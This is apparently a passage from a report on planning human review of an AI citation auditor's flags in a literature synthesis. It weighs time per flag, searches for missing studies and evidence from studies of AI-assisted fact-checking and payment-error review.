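A reviewer should set aside time to search for missing studies before she starts on the auditor's flags. The search finds fewer errors per hour than checking the flags does, but a single large missing trial could reverse the synthesis's conclusion. The auditor can save some of that time by giving each missing study's size, design and main result, along with the passage that reports the result.

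Five minutes per flag is an assumption. DeepMind's raters took about four minutes per sentence when they saw quotes, and they were slower with every form of assistance than without any. In the study by Irons and colleagues, passages made people faster, perhaps because participants had only the passages to read, whereas DeepMind's raters could also search the web.

A good report can save much more time over a whole paper. In *FactReview*, people with the tool's report found 9.4 of the issues on a reference list in 24.8 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 95.6 minutes without it. When the tool's report included points that human reviewers had not raised, people accepted 84.6% of them after checking the evidence. Like the contractors who deleted CriticGPT's bad comments, they rejected some of the tool's findings.

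A reviewer may also dismiss a correct flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-benefit payments that combined AI flags with ordinary human review of unflagged cases. In the simulation, failing to correct a flagged error did more damage than failing to flag one, because flagged cases got no second review, while unflagged cases could still get an ordinary check. In a literature audit, a second person could recheck dismissed flags on claims that support the main conclusion.

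The plan also depends on how strict the auditor is. If the auditor had the strict judge's error rates from the 624-citation test, it would raise about 109 flags on this synthesis, and checking them would take just over nine hours. The reviewer would have to start with the flags on claims that the conclusion depends on, stop when the time set aside for flags ran out, and mark the rest as unchecked.
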